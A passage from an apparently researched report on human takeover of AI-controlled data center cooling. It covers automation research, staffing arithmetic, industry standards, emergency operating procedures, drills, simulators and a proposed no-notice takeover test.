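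More automation went with better performance in routine operation (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance after a failure (−0.34). The analysis ranked conditions by whether their differences were statistically significant, so the correlations measure how consistent the effect was rather than how large. Most participants were students, and students new to a task have no long-practiced skill to lose, so the experiments are better evidence about awareness than about lost skill.

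The effect looked strongest where automation went from analyzing information to choosing the action. This isn't clearly a warning about AI cooling in particular, because by this measure most cooling staff had made that shift long before AI arrived. Google's recommendation system already chose the action in 2016, although operators carried it out, and fixed rules had been doing so in many buildings for years before that. The finding is also fragile, because only two of the experiments that covered this shift appear to have tested performance after a failure.

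*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested how the degree of automation affected licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale control-room simulator. With more automation, the crews' awareness rose and their performance during failures didn't fall. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data from such experiments can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) also studied a complex control task. Workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation.

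Wickens and colleagues reply that the nuclear study didn't test their claim, because the failure was in a plant valve and the automation, which helped crews carry out test procedures, kept working throughout. Each condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to reveal a difference, and the study measured awareness by asking which readings were important instead of what their current values were. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open for real workplaces.

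However, their main objection makes the study more relevant to cooling. In Phoenix, grid disturbances tripped chillers, and nothing in the incident report suggests that the control software failed first. An automated system that keeps working can help staff deal with broken equipment. The nuclear result is less relevant to failures like the one in Sydney, where the automatic restart was part of what went wrong. It also may not apply to staff with less training than licensed reactor crews.

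### Which tasks AI takes from cooling staff

None of these studies tested data center cooling operators, so conclusions about those operators are inferences. Google's announcement includes no measurements of its operators' skills before and after the AI took control. Measuring the change would require testing the same staff on diagnosis and restarts before AI control and again a year or more later, and comparing them with staff at a similar site that kept its fixed rules. Newcomers at the two sites would need a separate comparison because they have no earlier skill to lose.

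There is a good argument that AI control changes little. In a typical plant with a BMS, the work divides roughly as follows:

| Task | Before AI control | Under AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing routine setpoints | Mostly fixed rules | The AI |
| Tuning controls and correcting poor settings | Staff and contractors | Partly the AI |
| Rounds, maintenance and switching | Staff | Staff |
| Finding out why the plant is misbehaving | Staff | Staff |
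| Restarting tripped chillers | Automatic controls, then staff | Automatic controls, then staff |

The AI mostly replaces other software. An energy optimizer doesn't reset rooftop chillers, so staff who can't do that under AI control probably couldn't have done it under fixed rules either. Cooling technicians also do more hands-on work than the supervisors in Bainbridge's argument. They still open valves, replace pumps and isolate circuits, so they should keep their manual skills.

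This argument is convincing for manual skill, but tuning is an exception. An engineer who tunes a loop changes a setting, watches the temperature overshoot and learns how quickly that part of the plant responds. Tuning takes little time, but it is one of the few routine jobs that teach how the plant behaves when disturbed. The argument also assumes that fixed rules ran the plant before the AI did. At an older site where staff control important functions by hand, going straight to AI would take away much more practice.

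The other losses could still happen indirectly, through smaller teams, less familiar equipment behavior, unusual operating conditions and thinner safety margins.

Managers would decide whether to shrink teams, but AI control makes smaller teams easier to justify. Having fewer people could make operators more or less skilled. If half as many people deal with the same number of faults, each gets twice the practice. But the site would have fewer people who can act at the same time, which mattered in Sydney, and fewer quiet shifts on which a beginner works beside someone experienced.

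Technicians' familiarity with normal operation is harder to protect. Under fixed rules, they learn that the tower fans run slowly on a cool night, so fast fans suggest a fault. But an AI may speed up the fans on purpose to make the condenser water colder. Suppose that in 1,000 shifts, five real faults show up as odd settings. If fixed rules also produce five harmless odd settings, half of all odd settings point to a fault. If the AI produces 200 harmless ones, only one in 41 does. It would then be sensible for technicians to stop investigating odd settings, but they would miss faults. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

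Google's posting of the 2018 announcement, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), gives some evidence on the other side. Experienced operators learned about spreading the cooling load from the recommendation system, but they carried out that system's advice themselves. When the AI controls the cooling directly, they can learn only by watching, as Dan Fuenffinger did with the cold winter water. Both examples are also about saving energy, and neither shows that operators became better at recovering from a failure.

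Unusual operating conditions and thin margins matter because a takeover has to finish in time:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{act}} \le t_{\text{limit}}$$

A hypothetical data hall has 1 megawatt of servers, 50 cubic meters of chilled water, and chillers that won't restart once the water is above 20 °C. With no cooling, the water warms by one degree about every 3.5 minutes. Staff would have about 42 minutes to restart the chillers if fixed rules had kept the water at 8 °C, and about 28 if the AI had kept it at 12 °C to save energy. If they needed five minutes to notice the failure and 15 to reach and reset the chillers, they would have about 22 minutes to spare in the first case and 8 in the second.

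| Time to diagnose the fault | Water starts at 8 °C | Water starts at 12 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 12 minutes to spare | 2 minutes late |
| 25 minutes | 3 minutes late | 17 minutes late |

In this example, either slower diagnosis or warmer water alone makes the takeover fail, even though everyone still knows how to reset a chiller. Staff who learned under the old rules that they had about 40 minutes might also spend too long looking for the cause before they cut the computing load. A site can avoid the conditions in the second column by keeping the AI within the temperatures that the fixed rules used, but it would give up some savings.

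Skill makes much less difference in a dense liquid-cooled hall, where temperatures can become critical within seconds. Bainbridge wrote that failures this fast need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She thought engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

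## Staffing, training and certification of facility teams

If a data hall takes 20 minutes or more to overheat, staff may be able to restart the cooling plant in time, provided enough of them are on site and know how. The owner usually decides how many staff to keep on site. Laws, customers and insurers influence this decision, but mostly indirectly, and the industry's standards are voluntary.

### Who decides how many people are on shift

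Laws limit who may do certain jobs. In the US, for example, a technician needs federal certification to open a chiller's refrigerant circuit, but not to reset its controls after a trip. Labor law also helps determine the length of shifts, especially at night. In a 2023 staffing survey by Uptime Institute, 22% of respondents in Asia-Pacific reported shifts of more than 10 hours, compared with 13% in Europe. Long shifts leave people more tired, but they also mean fewer handovers, at which the next crew may not hear about a half-finished job.

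Governments have begun to treat data centers as critical infrastructure. The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, covers data center providers and requires them to plan for disruptions and train staff in cybersecurity. The UK government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, but neither measure specifies how many technicians must be on a shift.

Customer contracts usually promise a result, such as a maximum temperature or a response time, and let the operator decide how to achieve it. A contract can also make a voluntary standard binding on the operator by requiring certification under it. Insurers may want evidence too, and CENELEC's *Information technology* (2026), the European standard for running data centers, includes insurance reports among a site's documents.

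### Five people for one post

Keeping one person present at all times takes about five employees, as at an edge site, because a year has 8,760 hours and each employee works about 1,800 of them. *Critical facility operations*, published in the trade magazine Mission Critical, similarly gives ten operators as the minimum for keeping two people present around the clock.

Maintenance adds more hours. Van Loo (2015), in *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations*, describes a method that Uptime Institute uses. The manager adds up the year's hours for each trade separately, because ten electricians may not include anyone who can repair a chiller. In symbols, the number of people is

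$$N = \frac{H_{\text{shift}} + H_{\text{maint}} - H_{\text{both}}}{h}$$

where $H_{\text{shift}}$ is the hours of shift presence, $H_{\text{maint}}$ the hours of maintenance, $H_{\text{both}}$ the maintenance that people do while on shift, and $h$ the hours each person works. Two people at all times need 17,520 hours. With another 6,000 hours of maintenance, the site needs about 13 people if separate staff do the maintenance, but fewer than ten if the shift does all of it.

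Van Loo recommends this overlap because rounds and alarms rarely fill a shift. In an emergency, though, a technician who has just taken a pump apart can't leave it at once, and the plant is short a pump.

A team of ten also has little room for resignations. The table shows the workload when fewer people cover the same two posts:

| People on the team | Hours each per year | Overtime |
|---|---|---|
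| 10 | 1,752 | none |
| 9 | 1,947 | 8% |
| 8 | 2,190 | 22% |

Van Loo advises keeping overtime below 10%, a limit this team could meet after losing one person but not two. He describes a data center whose very qualified staff worked far more overtime than that and were showing signs of fatigue. Two weeks of training a year for each of the ten team members adds 800 hours, less than half of one full-time job.

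If each employee costs $100,000 a year, one post, which takes about five employees to staff, costs about $500,000 a year. In a 2025 survey reported by Donnellan and colleagues, one in five of 94 respondents put the cost of their latest major outage above $1 million. A post that prevented one $1 million outage every two years would pay for itself. Few sites have such expensive outages that often, so a manager who counts only the operator's own losses could make a reasonable case for cutting the post. But that calculation may leave out the money customers lose when a hall fails.

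### How many people an emergency needs

These calculations cover routine work, while an emergency depends on how much people have to do before time runs out. Suppose $m$ machines each need $r$ minutes of one person's work, the plant has $L$ minutes before a restart becomes impossible, and staff take $a$ minutes to notice the fault, diagnose it and reach the machines. The number of people must be at least

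$$n \ge \frac{m\,r}{L-a}$$

In the last section's example, staff had about 42 minutes to restart the chillers if the water started at 8 °C, and 28 minutes if an AI had kept it at 12 °C. If there are four chillers, each takes one person 10 minutes to restart, and staff need 18 minutes to reach them, the site needs two people in the first case and four in the second.

The site would then need about ten more employees to keep the extra pair on duty at all times. Their pay would probably exceed the cost of all the electricity used by the chillers for this 1-megawatt hall, and warmer water saves only part of that electricity. Keeping the water colder or making the automatic restart more reliable would be far cheaper. The danger is that the owner does neither and keeps two people on shift, which would no longer be enough.

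### What the standards ask for

Uptime Institute's *Data Center Site Infrastructure Tier Standard: Operational Sustainability* (2010) comes closest to setting a staffing number. Uptime grades data center equipment in four Tiers. At a Tier III site, staff can take any machine out of service for maintenance without interrupting the computers, and a Tier IV site can also lose one to a fault. The 2010 standard assesses how well people run the site, and it lists one or two qualified people for round-the-clock presence, depending on the Tier. Van Loo likewise gives one to two as the minimum that Uptime recommends for Tiers III and IV.

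The standard also covers trade licenses, written training records and regular requalification. It calls for shift staff to be qualified individually and as a team, which matters because two good technicians may never have worked through a failure together. For emergency operating procedures (EOPs), it lists classroom teaching, demonstrations "and/or" shift drills. A site could apparently meet this requirement with classroom teaching alone, so certification doesn't prove that staff have ever restarted a chiller by hand.

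Uptime wrote the standard long before AI cooling control, but some of it applies well. Under the standard, setpoints should reflect both the risk to availability and the cost of operation, so an owner who lets an AI run warmer water should be able to show that someone considered the lost ride-through time. The site also has to keep its written sequences of operation, which staff need to understand when control returns to the local fallback.

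Uptime Institute offers a Management and Operations (M&O) assessment for sites without Tier certification. Its *Management and Operations Guideline* calls for "enough" qualified employees or contractors to operate and maintain the site. A revised assessment, announced in *Uptime Launches Enhanced M&O Stamp of Approval* (2024), covers seven areas, including personnel management and emergency preparedness. It also gives operators access to a test of each employee's competence and confidence. Testing both makes sense because a technician who is confident but wrong may open a valve without asking first.

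CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, has just revised EN 50600-3-1, its standard for running data centers. CENELEC requires member countries to withdraw conflicting national standards by May 31, 2027, but this doesn't oblige operators to adopt the new one. The standard has requirements for emergency operating procedures and includes a "four eyes principle", under which a second person checks critical tasks. It excludes "people management" from its scope, though it has a short clause on human resources. None of its headings mentions drills or manual operation. ISO/IEC 22237-7, *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures*, has nearly the same scope. It is still a draft and will replace a 2018 technical specification.

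| | Staff numbers | Competence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime's Tier standard (2010) | One or two qualified people at all hours, depending on the Tier | Licenses, training records, requalification; drills are one option | Uptime |
| Uptime's M&O assessment | "Enough" qualified staff or contractors | Documented training; individual tests available | Uptime |
| EN 50600-3-1 (2026) | People management is out of scope | EOPs and a second person's check on critical tasks | The operator or an outside auditor |

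The usual list also includes two American standards. ANSI/TIA-942 mainly covers site design, including cabling, power and cooling, so a high rating is weak evidence of how well a site is staffed or its operators are trained. BICSI 009 covers operations and maintenance, but as recommended practice that each owner can adapt.

Certification also becomes a less reliable guide to a team's competence as people leave. According to Uptime Institute, its operational awards last three years for Gold, two for Silver and one for Bronze. If 15% of a team leaves each year, nearly 40% of the people Uptime assessed will have gone by the time a Gold award expires. If the owner has also switched to AI control by then, the remaining staff will be supervising a plant that behaves differently from the one they qualified on.

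### Recruits and certificates

Technicians often come from the electrical and refrigeration trades, building maintenance or the military, and may already have worked on generators or chillers. They still have to learn the particular site. Uptime's standard includes on-the-job training for new employees on the systems they will run.

Courses can teach the general part of the job. Uptime offers an Accredited Operations Specialist certificate, and in 2023 it bought CNet Training, a data center training company. Uptime says more than 90,000 people have completed its training programs, though these include courses for designers as well as operators. A certificate helps employers compare candidates, but it can't show whether someone knows a particular building, such as which valve isolates the third chiller.

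An apprentice can learn from an experienced colleague only if the site has two people on shift and one of them has time to teach. A site that cuts its night team to one person saves about five salaries but loses the shifts on which beginners would have learned. This loss would matter more under AI control, because beginners would also have less tuning to learn from.

Surveys from the 2010s suggest that employers are partly responsible for staff shortages, though operators complain that qualified people are hard to find. Uptime Institute's *Responding to operations skills shortage* (2019) reports that three in ten respondents considered their sites understaffed. In both 2011 and 2018, about three-quarters blamed budgets or management for understaffing, and slightly more than a fifth blamed a lack of qualified candidates. The industry has grown much larger since 2018, so the shortage of candidates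 may be worse now. The two explanations overlap, since an employer that won't raise pay will have more trouble finding people.

Operators seem to be planning to invest in staff as well as automation. Donnellan and colleagues found that 44% of 381 respondents planned to spend more on training and staffing in 2026, and 42% planned to spend more on automation.

### The argument over a minimum

Mission Critical's *Revealing the myth of single person continuous shift coverage* argues that every shift needs at least two people, because someone alone can't safely do much of the work and must either wait for help to drive in or go ahead without it, which often makes matters worse. It argues that two people with good procedures and training can resolve most cooling and generator incidents before they cause downtime. They can also apply the four eyes principle, checking each other's work.

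Differences between sites are a good reason not to copy another site's staffing minimum, but they don't justify having no minimum. Ron Davis of Uptime told Data Center Dynamics that there is no reliable rule of thumb. The correct figure depends on the equipment, the maintenance it needs and the contractors who can help. Opponents of a single minimum also argue that more people in the plant room means more chances to open the wrong breaker. That is a weak objection to a second person whose job includes checking the first one's work, though a stronger one to a tenth person.

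Van Loo's examples suggest that headcount alone can be misleading. One data center had two or three people on every shift, more than most sites Uptime sees, but only two people on the entire staff were qualified to operate and maintain the equipment. The rest had other main jobs. On most shifts, staff had to call in help if something went wrong. Another data center had no technicians on shift. Security guards watched the alarms and phoned for a technician, and the site relied on spare equipment until one arrived.

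Uptime's assessments similarly found too few staff at only 7% of data centers, inadequate qualifications at twice as many, and poor organization at even more. These sites had arranged their own assessments, so they were probably better run than average, and these problems may be more common elsewhere.

Van Loo also gives figures on "saves," incidents that never became outages. Spare equipment accounted for 38% of them. Staff accounted for 42%, either through proper maintenance or because technicians on site noticed a problem early. This supports employing good technicians, but it is weaker evidence for a night shift, because a day team can do much of the maintenance. The figures are also shares of recorded saves, so they don't show how many outages a year one more person would prevent.

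Staff are typically one of the largest items in a data center's operating budget, which gives owners a persistent reason to set staffing levels too low. Van Loo describes staff as a frequent target for cuts. The second or third technician will seem unnecessary on nearly every night, and good automation makes such nights more common. Van Loo advises managers to respond to a proposed cut by listing the maintenance and monitoring that would stop. Managers could also list the failures that the remaining team could no longer handle in time.

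Making that second list requires knowing how long a restart takes. Davis suggested that a well-designed drill before the Sydney outage might have shown Microsoft that it needed more people. An owner could check staffing at any site by timing the night team during a simulated failure and comparing the result with how long the hall takes to overheat.

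## Emergency procedures, drills and simulators

Timing a night team during a simulated failure tests both the people and the emergency operating procedure (EOP) they follow. Uptime Institute's *Procedures You Can Rely On* distinguishes EOPs from two kinds of procedure for normal operation. A method of procedure (MOP) gives the exact steps for an action that changes the state of critical equipment, such as opening a breaker or closing a valve. A standard operating procedure (SOP) controls how staff make changes and often includes several MOPs. MOPs and SOPs cover work such as draining a cooling tower for the winter, as staff did in Aurora, because staff can choose when to start and can stop if something looks wrong. Staff need an EOP once equipment has failed and the hall is warming.

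Uptime Institute advises most organizations to keep 20 to 40 emergency operating procedures (EOPs), 50 to 100 standard operating procedures and many more methods of procedure. One EOP should cover the loss of the building management system (BMS). FacilitiesNet's *Developing, Validating Emergency Operational Procedures Reduces Risk In Critical Facilities* warns that a dense hall can overheat within minutes of losing the cooling plant that the BMS runs. Sites also need a record of the normal position of every valve and breaker so staff can return the plant to its normal state.

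Weinschenk (2025), in *AI-generated operating procedures carry a safety risk*, explains that a MOP should be detailed, while an EOP should contain only the most crucial information, because people make more mistakes as steps get more complex. But leaving out too much is also dangerous. In 2017, staff at the software company GitLab were restoring a database with instructions that didn't mention that one tool could seem unresponsive before it returned a result. They assumed it had failed, tried to fix the problem by hand and accidentally deleted the main database. A chiller that runs checks for ten minutes before it starts could mislead staff in the same way, so the EOP should give the normal waiting time.

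Many operators don't keep their emergency operating procedures up to date or within easy reach, according to Uptime Institute's *Effective EOPs* (2024). Mission Critical Magazine's *Schedule Your Emergencies* describes a hypothetical manager who faces a power failure with binders from when the site was built 22 years earlier. FacilitiesNet's *Develop Site-Specific Emergency Operating Procedures For Critical Facilities* recommends reviewing the procedures at least once a year and keeping a paper copy on site and digital copies beside the equipment.

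AI could make these documents quicker to write, and 55% of the 630 respondents to an Uptime survey question would let it draft them. Weinschenk objects that AI drafts tend to leave out site-specific details, including steps that staff added after an accident. Writing a procedure and walking through it also teaches new staff how the systems interact and refreshes the skills of senior staff. If an AI already controls a site's setpoints, having AI write the procedures too would deprive staff of another chance to learn the plant.

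### An EOP for losing the chillers

The example below uses the 1-megawatt hall from earlier sections, which has 50 cubic meters of chilled water and chillers that won't restart once the water is above 20 °C. With no cooling, the water warms by one degree about every 3.5 minutes. One technician goes to the chillers, and a second stays at the BMS and handles steps 5 and 6 while the first is still working on step 4.

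| Step | Action | Time limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm | Compare the water temperature on the screen with the gauge on the pipe, and note what has stopped | Minute 3 | If the readings differ, use the higher one |
| 2. Protect people | Check for refrigerant alarms and for water near electrical equipment | Before anyone enters the plant room | If it isn't safe, stay out and go to step 5 |
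| 3. Check standby units | Switch off AI control, then start the standby pump and chiller | Minute 8 | If the water stops warming, skip step 5 |
| 4. Reset in order | Start with the chiller that serves the most heat. Check water flow, clear the fault and wait for the start-up checks | One attempt per chiller | If it doesn't start, go to the next one |
| 5. Shed computing load | Switch off half the load, then the rest | Water at 14 °C, then at 17 °C | Don't wait for a manager's approval |
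| 6. Escalate | Call the duty manager and the chiller manufacturer | Minute 10 | If no chiller is running, ask other sites to prepare to take over the work |
| 7. Record | Write down each action and its time | Throughout | Return to AI control only when temperatures are steady and the cause is known |

At full load, water that starts at 8 °C reaches 14 °C after about 21 minutes. It would reach 20 °C after another 21 minutes, or after another 42 if the load is halved at 14 °C. Switching off the remaining load at 17 °C leaves a margin for the heat still in the racks, so the chillers can start once someone has reset them.

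Step 5 uses temperatures rather than time limits because the time available depends on the AI's settings. An instruction to halve the load after 20 minutes, for example, would be about right for water that starts at 8 °C, but water that an AI had been keeping at 12 °C would be close to 18 °C by then. A site that adopts AI control therefore has to check every time limit in its EOPs, even if its equipment hasn't changed.

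Technicians may hesitate to switch off servers while a repair seems close. In 2008, the Irish company Hosting365 lost all seven of its chillers, and the temperature rose by about 2 °C a minute, according to Data Center Knowledge's *How Much Time, Once the Cooling Fails?* (2008). Staff traced the failure to an electrical short and a blown fuse within 10 minutes, but parts of the hall passed 40 °C within 15 minutes and servers began to shut down. Technicians also need to have the authority to switch off servers before an emergency begins. At a site that rents space to other companies, the servers belong to the customers, so their contracts would have to allow it.

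### Ways to rehearse

Uptime Institute's *How planning reduces impact of outages* (2019) says procedures work best when staff continually rehearse and update them. Each way of rehearsing leaves something out:

| Method | What staff do | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a failure around a table | Unclear roles, missing phone numbers | Whether the steps work on the equipment |
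| Walk-through | Go to each machine and point to the controls without using them | Locked doors, wrong labels, long walks | Whether the machines respond |
| Live transfer test | Switch to generators or standby machines as planned | Equipment that doesn't take over | Surprise and diagnosis |
| Deliberate failure | Cut power or stop a machine that is in use | Faults in both the equipment and the response | Failures too dangerous to cause |
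| Simulator | Run a copy of the controls connected to a model of the plant | Poor diagnosis, misplaced trust in readings | Physical work, and anything the model leaves out |

Many sites routinely run live transfer tests. The University of California, Davis, briefly switches its campus data center to a generator twice a year, according to its *Planned Maintenance* (2025). But a planned transfer can leave out the most important check for cooling, which is whether it restarts properly after losing power. In the monthly test at the Dutch data center operator BIT, the generators start before the site disconnects from the grid, so the cooling never stops. In its "biannual" black-building test, BIT cuts the power with the generators off, so the cooling stops and has to restart.

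Vantage Data Centers (2017) deliberately blacked out a whole campus while its backup systems kept the servers running. The test revealed a failed breaker and a generator fault, but spare equipment prevented either from affecting customers. The cooling plant also recovered faster than before, with a smaller rise in temperature.

### What Google and Facebook learned from drills

Google's disaster recovery testing program, DiRT, began in 2006 with role-playing exercises, according to *Google DiRT*. It grew into a yearly, multi-day event involving hundreds of employees. *Weathering the Unexpected* explains that Google deliberately breaks live systems and keeps key experts and leaders from taking part. If the response then fails, Google learns how much it depends on those people.

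In one exercise, Google simulated an earthquake by taking down a data center near its headquarters. Some teams moved their services to their own workstations, but the organizers disconnected the headquarters as well. The failure also disrupted the login systems, which locked most teams out of those workstations.

Other problems had little to do with computers. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next exercise, more than 100 people did, and the organizers discovered that the line could hold only 40. During a simulated long power cut, staff at a data center needed to buy diesel when their usual approvers were unavailable. They didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

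*The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, Google's interview with one of its data center engineers, describes a practice run of an emergency refueling. Staff had calculated how quickly the generators burned fuel, but not how long a delivery takes. They learned from the drill that a truck carrying 7,200 gallons can pump at most 300 gallons a minute, so unloading takes at least 24 minutes, plus the time to pass through security and connect the hoses. Pellerzi says AI has helped run Google's cooling plants for several years, but neither he nor *Weathering the Unexpected* describes a drill in which staff run a cooling plant without AI.

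Facebook drilled much more often. *Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes several "drain tests" a week, in which software moves users' traffic from one data center to others. In quarterly "storm" tests, Facebook also cut the data center off from the rest of its network. The first drain tests took more than 10 hours, but later ones could move all user traffic in under 40 minutes. In one test, web traffic returned at minute 55 but kept producing errors until an operator restored another service at minute 375, which revealed a hidden dependency.

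Moving traffic is a good way to shed computing load because users may not notice, but it could be too slow in a cooling failure. Forty minutes is nearly all the time available in the example hall. After a real network cable break, moving all the traffic out of one data center took about an hour and a half, though this included internal traffic as well as users'. Facebook's early drills also left the idle servers switched on, according to SiliconANGLE (2016).

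Drain tests are also fully automatic, and operators get involved only if something unexpected happens, so the tests show that the software works but give people little practice. In a talk published by the engineering conference @Scale (2026), the speakers said their organization made regular team drills mandatory because major outages are so rare that engineers hardly ever use their recovery tools.

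### When the test causes the outage

A live test can cause the failure it is meant to rehearse. Vocus, an Australian telecommunications company, lost power at a Sydney data center when its battery backup failed during a scheduled test, according to iTnews' *Vocus loses power at Sydney data centre*. Google's DiRT exercises have caused accidental outages and cost the company revenue. Routine maintenance can also cause outages. In 2017, work on a fire-suppression system at a Microsoft data center in Europe accidentally released gas, and the air handlers stopped automatically, as designed. DatacenterDynamics' *Fire suppression accident causes Microsoft Azure outage* reports that the temperature then rose until some systems shut down, disrupting customers for about seven hours.

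Nobody knows how often tests cause outages, partly because operators usually record a testing mistake as a power failure, as Donnellan and colleagues point out. The argument for testing is that a hidden fault will probably appear eventually, and it is better to find it while engineers are standing by. This argument is strong for faults a site can quickly undo, but weaker if the test could damage a chiller.

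Software companies reduce the risk by limiting how much a test can affect. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) describes Netflix's rules. Its experiments may together affect at most 5% of traffic in any region, stop automatically if customers suffer too much, and run only on weekdays from 9 to 5, when engineers are at work. Uber tests on a larger scale, moving all its cities to another region even at busy times. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (2026) reports about 43 such drills on the live service and more than 70 in a test environment.

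Cooling is harder to test in small pieces because a whole hall may share one water loop. Netflix's office hours would also exclude the night shift, which has the fewest people and most needs the test. A cooling test instead needs a temperature at which the organizers stop it and restart the chillers themselves. If a restart takes $t_r$ minutes and they want twice that long in reserve, the stopping temperature is

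$$T_{\text{stop}} = T_{\text{limit}} - 2\,t_r\,w$$

where $w$ is how many degrees the water warms per minute without cooling. In the example hall, $T_{\text{limit}}$ is 20 °C. With a 15-minute restart, the test has to stop at about 11.4 °C.

| Load during the test | Stopping temperature | Test time from 8 °C | Test time from 12 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 11.4 °C | 12 minutes | none |
| One quarter | 17.9 °C | more than 2 hours | more than 1 hour |

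At full load, the test would end before most teams had finished their diagnosis, and staff couldn't run it at all in a hall that the AI keeps at 12 °C. Moving most of the computing work elsewhere gives staff time for a complete takeover, but they feel less pressure, and some faults may appear only under heavy load. New sites can avoid this compromise by testing at full load before customers arrive, with electric heaters in place of servers.

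### What a training simulator has to reproduce

Staff can practice on a simulator without putting customers at risk. A digital twin seems an obvious starting point for one, though the twins in earlier sections serve other purposes. Phaidra and NVIDIA used one to train an AI agent, and the DCVerse project uses one to test an AI's actions before they reach the plant. Cundall's model helps engineers design cooling systems that survive a power failure. Wild reports that Cundall checked the model against water temperatures from a live power-loss test in October 2025. A training simulator needs the same kind of check, and it also has to reproduce the controls and their faults.

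| What to reproduce | Example | What trainees could wrongly learn without it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures minute by minute | Warm water reaches some chillers sooner than others | To reset the chillers in the wrong order |
| Equipment lockouts | A chiller waits 12 minutes to start, or won't start in hot water | That every reset works at once |
| False sensors | The screen stays at 10 °C while the water warms to 16 °C | To trust the screen |
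| Alarm floods | One voltage dip sets off hundreds of alarms | That the first alarm shows the cause |
| The AI's handover | Its last settings stay in force for 15 minutes, then change gradually | That a gradual change is a fault |

A twin that predicts hourly energy use well may get the first of these wrong, because hourly data shows little of what happens in the minutes after a failure. In Cundall's simulations, the chillers closest to the load received warmer water sooner than those in the middle of the pipe network. A model with a single average water temperature would miss this. *Chip to Chiller Experimental Cooling Failure Analysis of Data Centers* (2016) found that server power, fan speed and processor temperature rose more during a cooling failure when the aisle was enclosed, as it is in many halls. A model that treats the servers as a constant source of heat would give trainees too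 much time to respond.

The AI's behavior is the hardest part of a simulator to keep accurate. Pellerzi says Google's system uses weather forecasts to adjust the plant for conditions two hours ahead. Staff who take over just after such an adjustment would find a plant set up for weather that hasn't arrived. He also describes watching the system turn down a chiller and wondering why, then seeing it speed up the fans and pumps to do the same cooling with less power. The simulator should therefore run the same version of the AI as the plant and start each exercise from conditions the AI creates in practice. If the AI retrains every day, as DeepMind's building controller did, the simulator needs regular updates too.

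None of these three projects measured whether practice on a twin helps cooling staff take over, so the only evidence for data centers is indirect and comes from aviation and nuclear power. US nuclear operators train on simulators of their own control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment with licensed crews shows that researchers can use such a simulator to measure how people handle a failure, but it didn't test whether the training had made the crews better. The airline industry regularly trains pilots in simulators, yet nearly all the airline pilots that Casner and colleagues tested mishandled false airspeed readings. Practicing familiar failures is evidently not enough, so trainees also need to practice faults they don't expect, including some for which the EOP is wrong.

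A company could get better evidence on whether simulator practice helps by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its teams and then running the same live drill with every team. The cost would be easier to justify for an operator with many similar sites, since the sites could share a simulator. Technicians would still need to practice the physical work on the real machines.

### A test of takeover ability

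A useful takeover test would happen on an ordinary night, with no warning to the shift. The organizers would first move most of the computing work elsewhere, make sure nobody was working on the equipment, and post an observer at the plant who could stop the test. They would then switch off the AI and cause a fault that the local rules can't fix. For example, they could stop the running chillers and block the signal that starts one chiller's pump, as happened in Sydney. In a harder version, the screen would also show a false water temperature while the observer watched the real one.

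The organizers would have to decide how much outside help to allow. DiRT excludes experts on purpose. Pellerzi, however, says Google never leaves site staff to deal with a failure alone, and that engineers from around the world join a video call. Both approaches are reasonable, so a company could run the test once with help and once without. A large difference in the results would show that the site depends on people who may be asleep or unreachable.

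The observers should record when staff notice the fault, when they identify it, when the chillers restart and when cooling is stable. "Stable" needs a definition, such as water within 1 °C of its setpoint for 30 minutes, with enough chillers running for the hall's full load. The team passes only if the chillers restart before the water would have become too hot at full load, starting from the warmest temperature the AI is allowed to use. This deadline applies even if the test runs at a quarter of the load.

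In the example hall, a team that needs 31 minutes to restart the chillers would pass if the water started at 8 °C but fail if the AI is allowed to keep it at 12 °C. The owner could then lower the maximum water temperature the AI is allowed to use, add staff, improve the automatic restart or shed load earlier, and repeat the test.

One pass is weak evidence. If five night teams each take the test once and all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Twenty passes without a failure would lower that limit to 14%, but few sites could run that many live tests. Sites could run most of the tests on a simulator after using live tests to confirm that its times were realistic.

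A dense liquid-cooled hall needs a different standard. Experiments in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* indicate that a cooling failure can force a shutdown in less than a minute. The test for such a hall should first check, on a few racks, that the automatic controls protect the servers without human help. It can then measure how long the night shift takes to restore cooling to a hall that has already shut down.
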